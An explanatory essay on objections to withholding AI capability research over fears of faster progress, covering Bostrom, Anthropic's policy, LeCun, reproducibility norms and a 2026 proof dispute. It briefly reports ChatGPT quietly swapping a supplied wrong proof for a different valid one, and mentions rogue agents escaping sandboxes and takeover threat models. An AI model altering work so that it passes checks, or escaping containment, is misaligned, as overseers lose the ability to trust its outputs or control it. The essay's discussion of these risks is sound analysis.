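# Open-science objections to treating faster AI progress as a publication harm

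## What does it mean to call faster AI progress a harm of publication?

Open science is the practice of publishing methods, data, code and results so that anyone can check them and build on them. Research on artificial intelligence has largely followed it. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2016), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a field where researchers at Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Baidu regularly presented their latest work at conferences and posted it on public servers, sometimes with the source code. Some researchers and companies still withhold certain findings, partly for commercial reasons. Another reason is that publication would help other developers build more capable AI systems sooner. People who withhold findings for this reason count faster progress as a harm, even when nobody could use the finding directly to hurt anyone.

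Academic machine-learning researchers and open-source advocates either reject the claim that faster AI progress is a harm of publication, or accept it and deny that secrecy follows. The argument they object to is a chain of claims, some much stronger than others.

### Two hazards

Misuse hazard is the risk that someone uses a published finding or model to deliberately cause harm. Source code for autonomous weapons is a clear example, because anyone who downloads it can put it into a weapon. Bostrom thought releasing such code was undesirable and had not heard of anyone proposing it.

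Acceleration hazard is the risk that publishing a finding does harm by making AI capabilities advance sooner. For example, publishing a method that makes language models cheaper to train helps more developers reach a more capable model, and reach it earlier, even though the paper gives a reader with bad intentions no weapon.

The cheaper training method is a capability finding, meaning a result that helps build more capable AI systems, such as a training method or an architecture. Concerns about misuse apply poorly to such findings, for a reason Bostrom gave in 2016. Misuse involves particular applications, so a laboratory can withhold the weapons code and publish the rest. But basic machine learning research looks for general solutions to learning problems, and the resulting algorithms serve so many purposes that there is no separate dangerous part to withhold. Anyone who wants to hold back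 a general training method on safety grounds therefore has to argue mainly from its effect on the pace of the whole field.

The debate over open weights tends to blur the distinction between misuse and faster progress. Open weights are a trained model's numerical parameters, which a developer releases for anyone to download, run and modify. When the AI company Anthropic set out its position on them in July 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, based his argument on misuse. He feared that capable models might soon let attackers turn viruses into pandemic weapons, while a defence would take years to build. This argument depends on attackers being able to run the model, so it does not apply to a paper on training efficiency, although enough such papers may lead to a dangerous model sooner.

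### The steps of the argument

Withholding means not publishing a finding, or publishing it late or without key details. The case for withholding capability findings because of acceleration hazard has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Publication spreads a capability finding to developers who would otherwise lack it, or would get it later.
2. The spread brings advanced AI sooner, or tightens the competition between developers.
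3. Less time, or closer competition, means that developers complete less safety work before advanced AI arrives.
4. So whoever makes the finding should withhold it.

Premise 3 rests on the assumption that alignment research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what their designers intend, lags behind capabilities research. If alignment were already ahead and publication sped up both equally, faster AI progress would do little harm.

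The "or" in premise 2 joins two different mechanisms, since a finding may leave the date of advanced AI almost unchanged and still let four companies catch up with a fifth. The conclusion does not follow from the premises alone. It also requires that the lost safety work outweigh the benefits of publication and that no better remedy be available. Bostrom, for example, accepted a version of all three premises and still judged openness desirable for the near term.

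### Bostrom's two questions

Bostrom knew of no earlier academic work that addressed the subject directly. For the near term, he asked two separate questions, whether openness leads to faster AI development and deployment, and whether that is desirable. He defined openness as promptly releasing all relevant source code and platforms and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. This definition is broader than publishing findings but includes it, so his reasoning applies here with little adjustment.

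He gave a qualified yes to the question about speed. Software and knowledge about algorithms are non-rival goods, meaning one person's use leaves no less for others. Free release lets more people apply current techniques at little cost, though he expected the immediate effect to be small because so much was already public. Over a longer period, the effect depends partly on how openness changes the incentive to invest in research, and he found the effect of a general rule in favour of openness ambiguous. A single developer that opened up its basic research would probably speed progress somewhat.

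Bostrom mostly favoured faster AI progress. He noted that road accidents killed an estimated 1.2 million people a year, and that automated vehicles might eventually reduce that to a low number. He also considered harms, including military use, political surveillance, accidents in complex automated systems and lost jobs, but weighed them against favourable effects that seemed at least as plausible and the gains from economic growth. He concluded that from a near-term perspective, "pretty much any form of increased openness is desirable". On that view, the acceleration that publication causes is a benefit.

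He saw the long term differently, because there he was concerned with systems at or above human level and with what he called the control problem, which is how to design such systems to do what their designers intend. Faster progress leaves less time to solve it. He argued that safety researchers are likely to share their work anyway, so more openness across the field helps them less than it helps everyone else, and safety falls behind in relative terms. But he also gave long-term reasons to welcome faster progress. Almost 1 per cent of the world's population dies each year, and if advanced AI arrived earlier, more people now alive might enjoy its benefits. It might also prevent other catastrophes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic.

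Bostrom then judged all these effects relatively weak, since he thought that slightly more openness would change the pace of AI progress modestly at most. He therefore gave little weight to the popular form of the worry, that papers make AI arrive too soon.

### The race argument

Bostrom gave the most weight to competition. If every developer has the same algorithms, the remaining differences in performance come mainly from computing power and data, and more developers will be close to the lead. He thought this would take two options away from the leader. The first is to pause. Suppose that a control mechanism takes six months to design, build and test, and that nobody can start until the rest of the system works. A developer with a year's lead can do this work and stay ahead, but one whose rival is three weeks behind would lose the lead, perhaps to someone less careful. The second option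 is to accept a slower system for safety. If the safe version runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one, only a developer with a large lead can choose it.

The number of rivals matters, as well as how close they are. With more rivals, it is more likely that at least one team will go ahead without safeguards, and harder for the teams to agree on restraint.

Bostrom explained in a footnote why secrecy widens the gaps between developers. Suppose an advanced system requires *k* key ideas, and each researcher hits on any given idea at a rate *r* per year. After *y* years, a lone researcher has a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A group of *n* researchers who pool their work has each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*nry*), and all of them with probability *q*^*k*. The group is therefore (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed,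 a ratio that grows with the number of ideas. With invented values of *r* = 0.1, *y* = 5 and *n* = 10, the ratio is about 2.5 when the system requires one idea and about 100 when it requires five. Publication brings the five-idea case closer to the one-idea case, because everyone shares the earlier ideas and the winner only has to add the last.

Bostrom called the model too simple to be realistic, but it is still useful because it links the benefit of secrecy to a drawback. A large lead would let a developer pause, and it would also let the developer keep the gains of advanced AI to itself. In the paper, published in *Global Policy* in 2017, Bostrom listed the racing dynamic as a central concern about openness and the lower risk of monopoly as one of its attractions.

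He also limited the race argument in time. If advanced AI is still far off, whatever researchers publish today will have spread anyway by the time the race becomes close. A project could therefore start open and become closed later. But as he noted, a developer free to close at will cannot offer its openness as a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI. Somebody also has to judge when the late stage has begun. He exempted openness about safety techniques from the worry entirely, so long as it did not reveal too much else.

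### Anthropic's publication policy

Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time), has adopted the argument as a stated policy. Its *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the company's research into three kinds: capabilities; methods for training models to be more helpful, honest and harmless; and the study of whether models really are aligned. The capabilities category included work that makes language models more efficient or improves reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward. Anthropic wrote that it generally does not publish such work because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". The only reason it gave was acceleration hazard, not misuse.

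The company said it had also held back its product, the model Claude. It trained the first version in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and began to deploy it publicly only once the gap between Claude and the best public systems had narrowed.

The sentence on publication was still on Anthropic's website in late July 2026. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from February, adds that the company publishes most of its technical research on longer-term safety, which fits the same division. It is harder to tell how strictly Anthropic applies the policy, because the word "generally" allows exceptions and a company that sells models has a commercial reason to keep the same methods to itself.

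The line between alignment and capabilities work is also blurry. In a 2023 document, Anthropic classed Constitutional AI, a published training method that replaces much of the human feedback on a model's answers with feedback from an AI system, as alignment work. In the same document, it called the method an early sign of the feedback loops that could make AI progress especially swift. When a safety method is also a capability finding, someone has to decide which of the two to treat it as.

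### Why speed matters more in 2026

Bostrom had human researchers in mind. By 2026 developers were using AI systems for a growing share of the work, which raises the prospect of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly do the research that produces more capable AI systems. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) explain in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that this could speed up progress because many copies of an automated researcher could work in parallel and around the clock, as far as computing power allows. Safety research might not keep up, because safety is harder to measure than capability and so may be harder to automate. Governments and other institutions already take years to respond to a new technology.

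If that is right, a published method could save a rival some months of work, and the rival's AI systems could also start improving on it at once. But Chan and colleagues regard the evidence as limited, expect that shortages of computing power could dampen the acceleration, and allow that defensive uses of AI might advance faster than offensive ones. They leave open whether the acceleration would be good or bad overall.

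Anthropic is similarly unsure but has acted anyway. The company reported in June, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model, that it saw no sustained doubling of its pace of progress attributable to AI. It nevertheless gave Fable 5, the generally released version, filters that detect requests for help with frontier model development, such as building large-scale training systems, and pass them to an older model. Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, preserved Anthropic's original justification, which cited "the ability of recent models to accelerate their own development". The first version of the safeguard limited the model's help without telling the user. Futurism reported that Anthropic apologised after protests and made the intervention visible.

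This restraint applies to a product. It reduces the assistance customers get but removes nothing from the scientific literature, so complaints about the filters do not automatically count against withholding papers. The underlying worry is the one in premise 2, but its target is narrower than in 2023. Anthropic was particularly concerned about speeding up other developers whose safeguards might be weaker than its own. Although Anthropic has acted more explicitly on acceleration hazard than any other company, it does not claim to have measured the hazard and remained uncertain how severe it was. In February it had called acceleration a "difficult-to-analyze caveat" to its finding that current risks were low.

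### Where the objections strike

Some critics deny premise 1 because other groups can rediscover a withheld finding independently. If rivals will have the method within months, secrecy delays them very little. Others object to premise 2's treatment of competition as a danger. They argue that withholding concentrates knowledge in a few firms, and that a field with few competitors has its own dangers. Safety researchers who depend on published methods dispute premise 3, because they could not do safety work without them.

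The remaining objections would stand even if all three premises were true, because they dispute whether those premises justify withholding findings. One is that secrecy breaks the norms that let scientists share and check each other's results, a harm the argument leaves out. Another is that the developer who withholds a finding also judges whether the reason is good, and outsiders can't check that judgment because they haven't seen the finding. Finally, some people who want AI development to go more slowly would rather slow it directly, by agreement or by law, than by withholding research.

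## Who objects, and what exactly do they deny?

People who object to withholding knowledge fall into three groups. Some deny that faster AI progress is harmful. Others accept that it may be, but think secrecy is the wrong remedy. The rest accept the danger and agree that secrecy might reduce it, but expect secrecy to do more harm than it prevents.

Most of the objectors were arguing about open weights, or about laws that would limit who may build or use AI models, and some of those arguments do not apply to a paper on a training method. Few were writing about capability findings. Several objectors hold more than one of these views.

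### Faster progress as a benefit

Yann LeCun is the most prominent person to deny that faster progress is harmful. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for helping to develop deep learning. He was chief AI scientist at Meta and now heads his own company, AMI Labs.

In a May 2023 interview for JoongAng Ilbo's *Human extinction from AI? "I have never believed it for one second"*, LeCun said that delaying AI research only makes things worse, because more research is how people will learn to make AI safer. He accepted regulation of consumer products but not of the technology itself. Aircraft became safe through decades of trial and correction, and he expected AI to do the same. He also said that technology advances further when people share it than when they own it.

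In September 2024, Yann LeCun complained that companies such as OpenAI and Google limit the sharing of scientific information to keep their advantage, and he called for openness so that AI could advance rapidly, according to Asia Business Daily's *Yan Lecun, Co-Director of Global AI Frontier Lab*. Because his complaint is about scientific findings, it applies directly to withholding them. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, an account of his appearance at the VivaTech technology fair in Paris in June 2026, lists talk of restricting publications among his reasons for leaving Meta.

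LeCun therefore agrees with Anthropic that sharing findings speeds up the field, but he considers the extra speed a reason to share.

LeCun's confidence rests partly on a low opinion of current systems. In a June 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he described large language models as good at storing stated knowledge and repeating it on request. He granted that they can invent a little in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but said that self-improvement hardly extends to other domains. He expected human-level AI to take much longer than two or three years.

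LeCun repeated the point in the autumn, after Amodei had called for a slower pace at the frontier. Alliancy's *Pour Yann Le Cun, "les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine"* (2026) reports that he told students in Paris on 16 September that language models are not a viable path to human-like intelligence. The headline of Forlini's (2026) interview, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, sums up his position on 1 October. Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, reported that in the same interview he blamed recent incidents with rogue AI agents on leaky sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test such agents. In Seoul on 12 October he called an AI takeover science fiction, arguing that AI develops gradually across many fields, so no system will suddenly appear with the power to dominate people. Park (2026), in *Yann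 LeCun: "AI ruling humanity is science fiction"*, also quoted him as saying that, with proper safety standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft.

His exception for coding and mathematics is a large one, because much of AI research consists of writing and testing code. A system that improves only at programming could still speed up the work on its successor. Dean Ball, an OpenAI employee who writes a newsletter in a personal capacity, described new evidence on this in November (Hyperdimensional, 2026). METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had studied Anthropic from the inside. It concluded that by October 2026 the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. In June, Anthropic had reported no sustained doubling attributable to AI. By November it was telling prospective investors that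 it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress.

Other researchers doubted METR's result. Some found it hard to assess because Anthropic had removed so much data from the public version, and others thought fast-growing spending on computing power explained the gains. Even if METR is right, a doubling on well-specified tasks is far from a machine running its own research programme. But it makes LeCun's remark that self-improvement is confined to code and mathematics much less reassuring, since AI developers use those skills.

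LeCun's comparison with aircraft depends on failures being small enough to survive and learn from, not on how capable language models are. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, and each crash left the rest of the world intact. People who worry about the control problem fear a failure that nobody could correct afterwards. LeCun answers that progress will be gradual, so most of his case against fearing faster progress depends on that forecast.

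LeCun's own research also complicates the argument. AMI Labs works on world models, systems that learn to predict how their surroundings will change, and he expects the next revolution in AI to come from them. If he is right, papers about training language models bring human-level AI hardly any closer, so withholding them achieves little. The concern would then apply to papers about world models instead.

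The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also play down the effects of speed, for a different reason. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI to electricity and the internet. It distinguishes between progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications, and adoption by businesses and public institutions. It argues that adoption takes decades because organisations have to change how they work and people are cautious where mistakes are dangerous. If they are right, a paper that brings a method forward by six months brings its effects on society forward by much less, and governments have longer to respond than the pace of research suggests. They do not claim that AI is harmless. Their argument is weaker inside AI companies, which can use a better model in their own research almost at once.

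### LeCun's printing press

LeCun often compares restrictions on AI to restrictions on printing. He made the comparison in a conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, a clip of which circulated as *Why the Ottoman empire banned the printing press* (2024). Later, at VivaTech, he said that the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire had tried to resist the press, which went on to bring mass literacy, the Enlightenment and the end of feudalism. In his view, anyone who blocks language models as too dangerous is a "medieval obscurantist".

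LeCun objected to different restraints in different speeches. At the United Nations he opposed limits on access to AI and bans on open models. At VivaTech he also objected to the United States government's decision to block foreigners from using Anthropic's Fable and Mythos 5. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) quotes him as saying there, "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no." In a post on 22 November, reproduced in full in NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026), he accused Amodei of exaggerating dangers so that open models would become illegal and Amodei would stay in control. He compared this to the Ottomans banning Arabic printing to keep control of religious dogma. The accusation is mainly about motives, and Amodei had written in July that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open weights.

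The history is more doubtful than LeCun suggests. As NDTV pointed out, Arabic printing had begun in Aleppo by 1706, and Sultan Ahmed III allowed Ibrahim Müteferrika to set up an Arabic-script press in the capital in 1727. Historians also question the stories of earlier bans. Kathryn Schwartz, for example, argued in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?* (2017) that the evidence for them is thin. Arabic-script printing did come late to the Ottoman capital, more than 250 years after Gutenberg, but a ban is only one possible explanation.

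The comparison with a printing ban would fit withholding badly even if the history were sound. A ruler who bans printing stops other people from publishing, whereas a company that keeps its own training method secret leaves any other group that finds the method free to publish it. The company is more like a craftsman guarding a trade secret. A printing ban is more like a legal ban on open weights, which is what LeCun was usually attacking.

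LeCun also assumes that AI is relevantly similar to a printing press. Xataka, a Spanish technology site that covered the VivaTech talk, reported his view that current AI spreads human knowledge but does not yet create any. Acceleration hazard concerns later systems that might do research and act on their own. The history of books will not persuade someone who expects such systems, because printing presses could not improve their own design.

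If the late arrival of printing deprived Ottoman readers of generations of learning, then delaying a useful technology is itself a harm, and anyone who withholds a finding has to count that harm, as Bostrom did.

### Granting the danger and refusing the remedy

Ball accepts more of the worry than LeCun does. He distinguishes two ways a technology can contribute to its own improvement. In weak recursion, the technology is an important input to making more and better versions of itself, as when Iron Age smiths used iron to make more iron or railways carried the materials for new track. In strong recursion, the technology plans and develops its successor by itself. Ball sees ample evidence of weak recursion in AI and almost none of strong recursion. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects human researchers did most of the specifying.

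He wrote that weak recursion could raise AI capabilities faster over the next year or so than anything before it, and significantly increase the risks in fields such as cryptography and chemical design. He supports laws that keep humans in practical control of AI development. He would also require the largest companies to admit outside evaluators to their development teams, disclose worrying incidents and undergo audits.

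In Hyperdimensional, Ball opposes a ban on using AI to improve AI, partly because the abilities that let AI improve AI also produce benefits such as new medicines and materials. He also points out that every frontier developer relies on AI tools for safety work, such as monitoring other AI systems and studying how models work internally. Some of that safety research can also improve capabilities.

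Ball was writing about a research practice and did not discuss publication. His reasoning is still relevant to it, because his remedies apply to what companies do with their systems and would leave researchers free to publish. Someone who trusted those remedies would have less reason to want secrecy. But the remedies do not address the race argument, because auditors at one company cannot stop its published methods from helping a rival in a country that has no auditors.

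Narayanan and Kapoor also belong partly in this group. They used the term nonproliferation for policies that limit how many people can obtain powerful AI, such as export controls, licences and bans on open weights. They thought such policies were hard to enforce and likely to leave society dependent on a few companies, and they preferred to strengthen society's defences against misuse and accidents from any source. The policies they criticised apply to models and hardware, and their point about enforcement applies to research findings only to the extent that other groups can rediscover what a developer withholds.

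Amodei takes a similar position on open weights. In his July statement for Anthropic, he wrote that open models may carry a higher risk than closed ones because developers cannot monitor or withdraw them. But he rejected a ban on their use by American businesses, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate businesses. He instead asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China, action against industrial-scale distillation (using one model's outputs to train another), and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

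Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States has, and he thinks this danger doesn't depend on whether anyone releases the weights. He opposes distillation because he thinks that a shortage of chips holds China back and that distillation partly makes up for the shortage by requiring much less computing power than training from scratch. A published method for training with less computing power would have the same kind of effect. Amodei did not mention papers in the statement, but someone who shares his fear could have little objection to many open models and still want to withhold findings about efficiency.

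### When secrecy is the greater danger

In his July 2023 essay *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, criticized proposals for governments to license and monitor the development of powerful AI models. He took seriously the possibility that AI would become extremely powerful, and argued that this would make restrictions more dangerous, because the few people with full access would gain enormous power over everyone else. He also argued that society would lose some of the gains of the Enlightenment, when knowledge and political power spread beyond a small elite.

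Howard was writing about legal limits on building and releasing models. His central worry is unequal power, which secret findings can also produce, so much of his argument also applies to withholding research. It is somewhat weaker there because people can do less with a paper than with a model. Anyone with modest hardware can run a small open model, but a method for training a frontier model is of little direct use to a reader who can't afford the computing power.

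Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which hosts openly shared models and datasets, told a US House committee in June 2023 that open science and open-source AI make companies more accountable and let many smaller firms build with the technology. His defense of open science clearly covered research findings, but he described the benefits of openness without weighing them against the risk of faster progress, so he fits this group only loosely. The original version of the July 2026 open letter on open weights, in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, lists Hugging Face among the first signatories.

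### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The letter responded to events in Washington. A Chinese company had released Kimi K3, an open-weights model that came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering measures against such models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research through distillation, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, shared the letter on 24 July in what Fortune (2026) described as his first post on X.

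Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) reproduces the full text. The signatories begin with the success of open-source software since the 1980s. They argue that open weights let universities, public bodies and small companies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch. They also expect open weights to strengthen competition and keep customers from depending on one supplier.

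The signatories concede "real and distinct risks", because nobody can recall weights after release and modified versions are hard to trace. They reply that defenders of computer systems need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect. If society relied on a few closed models, each would be a single point of failure. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing power, pay for shared datasets and tools, avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, and not treat all distillation as theft.

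More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. OpenAI and Google joined over the first weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only frontier developer to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A few signatories are devoted to open research and software, such as EleutherAI, Mozilla and the Linux Foundation. Most of the others are businesses, and none is a university.

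The letter deals with the risk of misuse and lists faster innovation as one of the benefits. It does not mention scientific papers. Its argument about competition applies fairly well to research findings, because a new company needs methods as well as models. Its argument about defence does not, because a paper on training efficiency gives a network's defenders no tool they can run. Signing the letter is also poor evidence of support for open publication, since the signatories include OpenAI and Google, which LeCun had named in 2024 as companies that limit the sharing of science.

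Amodei's reply was the most detailed from a company that refused to sign. He agreed that open weights widen access, strengthen competition in at least some uses and give customers more control. He disputed the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, and wanted testing before release to settle the matter.

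Other critics were harsher about the models or the motives. In *AI #179 Part 2*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz claimed in a section heading that open-weight frontier models are unsafe and that nothing can fix this. He read the letter as a response to the possible ban on Chinese models, and thought Huang was defending open models partly for Nvidia's commercial reasons. Axios noted that OpenAI and Google still depend on the closed business model that Anthropic was left to defend alone.

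Scott Alexander, who writes about AI risk, took a neutral position the following month in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He expected criminals to misuse open models but thought governments would react after the first serious damage. He wrote that most AI safety organisations had also stayed quietly neutral.

In a footnote, Alexander recalled that he and several others had objected to OpenAI's original plan to be open. At the time, they knew little about the importance of computing power and assumed that advanced AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who obtained one to become a frontier laboratory. He finds today's situation less frightening because people who download a model can use it but cannot improve on it. His old fear was that the knowledge needed to build AI would spread, which is also the concern behind withholding capability findings.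 On his account, the high cost of computing power has weakened that fear, though a finding that sharply reduced the cost of training would revive it.

### What researchers think

In September and October 2019, three years before ChatGPT's release, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers about publication (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). They wrote to 3,030 people who had presented papers at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences, and 524 (17 per cent) completed at least part of the survey. People with strong views on AI governance may have been more willing to answer.

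Most respondents supported sharing all aspects of research openly, but they disagreed about what researchers must always share. Eighty-four per cent said researchers must always share a high-level description of their methods, while only 22 per cent said the same of the trained model. The norm of publishing methods was therefore much stronger than the norm of releasing weights, and opinions about open weights are a poor guide to opinions about withholding findings. Even the 84 per cent might have tolerated some withholding, because a high-level description can leave out details that other researchers need to repeat the work.

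Fifty-nine per cent of respondents also supported review before publication for "work that has some chance of adverse impact". That phrase could cover faster AI progress as well as misuse, so the figure does not show which harm they had in mind. Supporting review also does not mean supporting secrecy, since a reviewer may decide that the paper should be published.

Other answers bear on the reasons for withholding. Zhang and colleagues found that 68 per cent of the researchers they surveyed wanted AI safety to receive higher priority than it had. But the respondents also rated how important it was for companies and governments to manage various issues over the next ten years, and they rated the risk from competition between the United States and China lowest, at about 1.8 on a scale from 0 to 3. The American public had rated it 2.5. The respondents may have cared less about the race than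 the public did, or, as Zhang and colleagues suspected, may have doubted that careful management would help.

Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023 and found them divided over whether faster or slower progress would be better for humanity. Neither LeCun's view that speed is good nor the opposite view was therefore unusual among researchers.

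## Does withholding findings break the norms that make science reliable?

Most of the machine-learning researchers who answered a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues thought authors must always share at least an outline of their methods. That expectation is much older than their field. The American sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known account of it in a 1942 essay now usually called *The Normative Structure of Science*. He described four norms that scientists feel bound by, even when they break them.

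Universalism means scientists judge a claim by impersonal criteria, regardless of who makes it. Communalism, which Merton called "communism", means findings belong to the scientific community and the discoverer keeps only the recognition. Disinterestedness means researchers answer to expert peers, regardless of what they stand to gain from a result. Organized scepticism means the community suspends judgment until it has examined the evidence and logic.

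Universalism and disinterestedness can survive some secrecy, since a closed group can still judge its members' work fairly, but communalism cannot. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis of this norm" and gave the example of Henry Cavendish, an eighteenth-century English scientist who left many of his discoveries unpublished. Merton thought that scientists might admire Cavendish's modesty but that it was misplaced, because he had a duty to share what he knew. Organized scepticism also depends on publication, because the person most likely to find a mistake may be a stranger to the author and has to see the evidence.

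Scientists have never followed these norms perfectly. In 1974, Ian Mitroff reported that the 42 Apollo moon rock scientists he interviewed also defended secrecy, partly as protection against rivals who might publish first. But scientists who guard their priority must eventually publish to claim it, while a developer worried about acceleration hazard may never have a reason to publish.

### Checking, debt and credit

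Critics of withholding findings often conflate three complaints: outsiders cannot check an unpublished result, people who draw on shared knowledge owe something back, and researchers need publications for credit and careers.

The complaint about checking is strongest when someone announces a result but withholds the evidence, because the public then has to take the result on trust. A developer that says nothing about a training method asks nobody to believe anything, and Anthropic's policy on capabilities research mostly leads to this kind of silence. Even so, the company may miss mistakes that an outsider would have caught, and other groups may repeat experiments that have already failed. But the company has a strong incentive to catch its own mistakes, since a training method that doesn't work wastes its money.

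The complaint that developers owe a debt to earlier published research applies even to a finding that nobody doubts. Today's leading language models descend from the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers published in 2017, and their developers have drawn on much other published work. Merton read Newton's remark about standing on the shoulders of giants as acknowledging this kind of debt. A company that uses published research and returns nothing looks like a free rider. That is a good argument against secrecy for profit, but a weaker one against a developer who sincerely fears acceleration hazard. Nobody has a duty to repay a debt in a way that harms others, and a developer could repay this one by publishing safety research.

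According to Merton, recognition is the only property a scientist has in a discovery, and scientists earn it by publishing. The economists Partha Dasgupta and Paul David argued in *Toward a New Economics of Science* (1994) that rewarding whoever is first gives researchers a reason to disclose results quickly. Withholding removes that reason, and a young researcher who leaves a company may have little to show a university. These are real losses, but they have less to do with whether the findings are reliable, and employers can partly make up for them with pay.

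### What an outsider needs to reproduce a result

A study is reproducible if others can repeat it from what its authors published and get the same result. Suppose a company reports a training method that brings a language model to the same test score with half the computing power. To reproduce that result, an outsider needs the code, the settings, the data and enough computing power.

Without the code, an outsider has to rebuild the method from the paper's prose. If the rebuilt version fails, it is hard to tell whether the claim is false or the outsider misread the paper. For *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019), Edward Raff tried to implement the methods of 255 papers without using their authors' code. He succeeded with 162 of them, or 63.5 per cent. When he wrote to authors with questions, he succeeded with about 85 per cent of the papers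 whose authors replied and about 4 per cent of those whose authors did not. Researchers who write clear papers may be more willing to reply, so the replies may not explain the whole gap. Still, a published paper can leave out a lot that only its authors know.

Settings include how fast the model adjusts during training, when training stops, and the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of a run. An outsider who has the code but not the settings may get a different score and not know why. Henderson, Islam and colleagues, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2018), ran one algorithm ten times and changed only the seed. When they split the runs into two groups of five, the groups' averages differed so much that they could have come from different algorithms. If a company reports only its best run, the result may therefore be due to luck.

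Without the data, an outsider cannot tell whether an improvement comes from the method or from better training text. Nor can they rule out leakage, which occurs when information about the test gets into training and inflates the score. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in Machine-Learning-Based Science* (2023), Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews of research that uses machine learning and found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. They also reanalysed studies that predicted civil wars. Four of these had claimed that complex models clearly outperformed logistic regression, a simple, decades-old statistical method. The advantage disappeared after Kapoor and Narayanan corrected the leakage.

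Kapoor and Narayanan noted that nobody could have caught those errors from the papers alone, without the code and data. They studied scientists who use machine learning as a tool, so their figures do not give an error rate for capability findings. But the lesson about missing details still applies, because a developer that publishes a training method without the data and code withholds what a sceptic would need to find this kind of mistake.

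Publication does not supply the computing power needed to repeat an experiment. A university group with every file may be able to repeat it only on a small model, and an effect that appears in a small model may vanish in a large one. A developer can partly make up for this by releasing the trained model or letting outsiders query it. Outsiders can then confirm the model's score, but not that the new method caused it.

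Conferences have tried to make research easier to reproduce, mostly by encouragement. NeurIPS introduced a reproducibility programme in 2019, and Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues reported in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2021) that almost three-quarters of accepted papers that year came with code, up from about half the year before. For the 2025 conference, the organisers rejected any submission without a completed checklist, which covered details such as data, settings and computing power. Authors could decline to release code if they explained why, and reviewers could not reject a paper for that alone unless the code was central to its contribution. The organisers still asked for some reasonable way to verify the results, such as limited access to a closed model. The rules therefore allow a good deal of withholding, and they don't apply to findings that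 nobody submits.

### The 2026 dispute over OpenAI's mathematics

Mathematicians can usually check a result without a laboratory, because a complete proof contains all the evidence for it. They were therefore quick to object when AI companies began announcing results in unfamiliar ways. In June 2026 a working group published the Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics, which the International Mathematical Union endorsed. The declaration criticizes companies for announcing results in press releases and blog posts, often without a paper, according to The Indian Express' *Why hundreds of mathematicians have backed a declaration against unchecked AI use*.

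One of the mathematicians' examples concerned a capability finding. Google DeepMind announced in 2024 that its system AlphaProof had solved three difficult competition problems, but it didn't publish the methods in a peer-reviewed journal until more than a year later. Jim Portegies, a mathematician at Eindhoven University of Technology, told Scientific American that people working on AI proofs often retreat into secrecy because of commercial interest. He did not mention a wish to slow AI down as a reason.

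#### Navier–Stokes

The larger dispute began on 8 September, when OpenAI published *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether a smooth flow can break down. OpenAI said an internal system had proved that it can. The company released a written proof and a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every logical step. Until then, it had described the result only on a press call. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* noted that the published documents made a narrower claim than the announcement.

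Within a month, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) showed in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* that the Lean version does not match the written proof. To illustrate the danger, they gave ChatGPT a wrong proof of the fact that the polynomial *p*(*x*) = *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. The proof factorised the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked ChatGPT to put this argument into Lean, it returned a valid proof that used the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted that proof, although the argument they had supplied was wrong.

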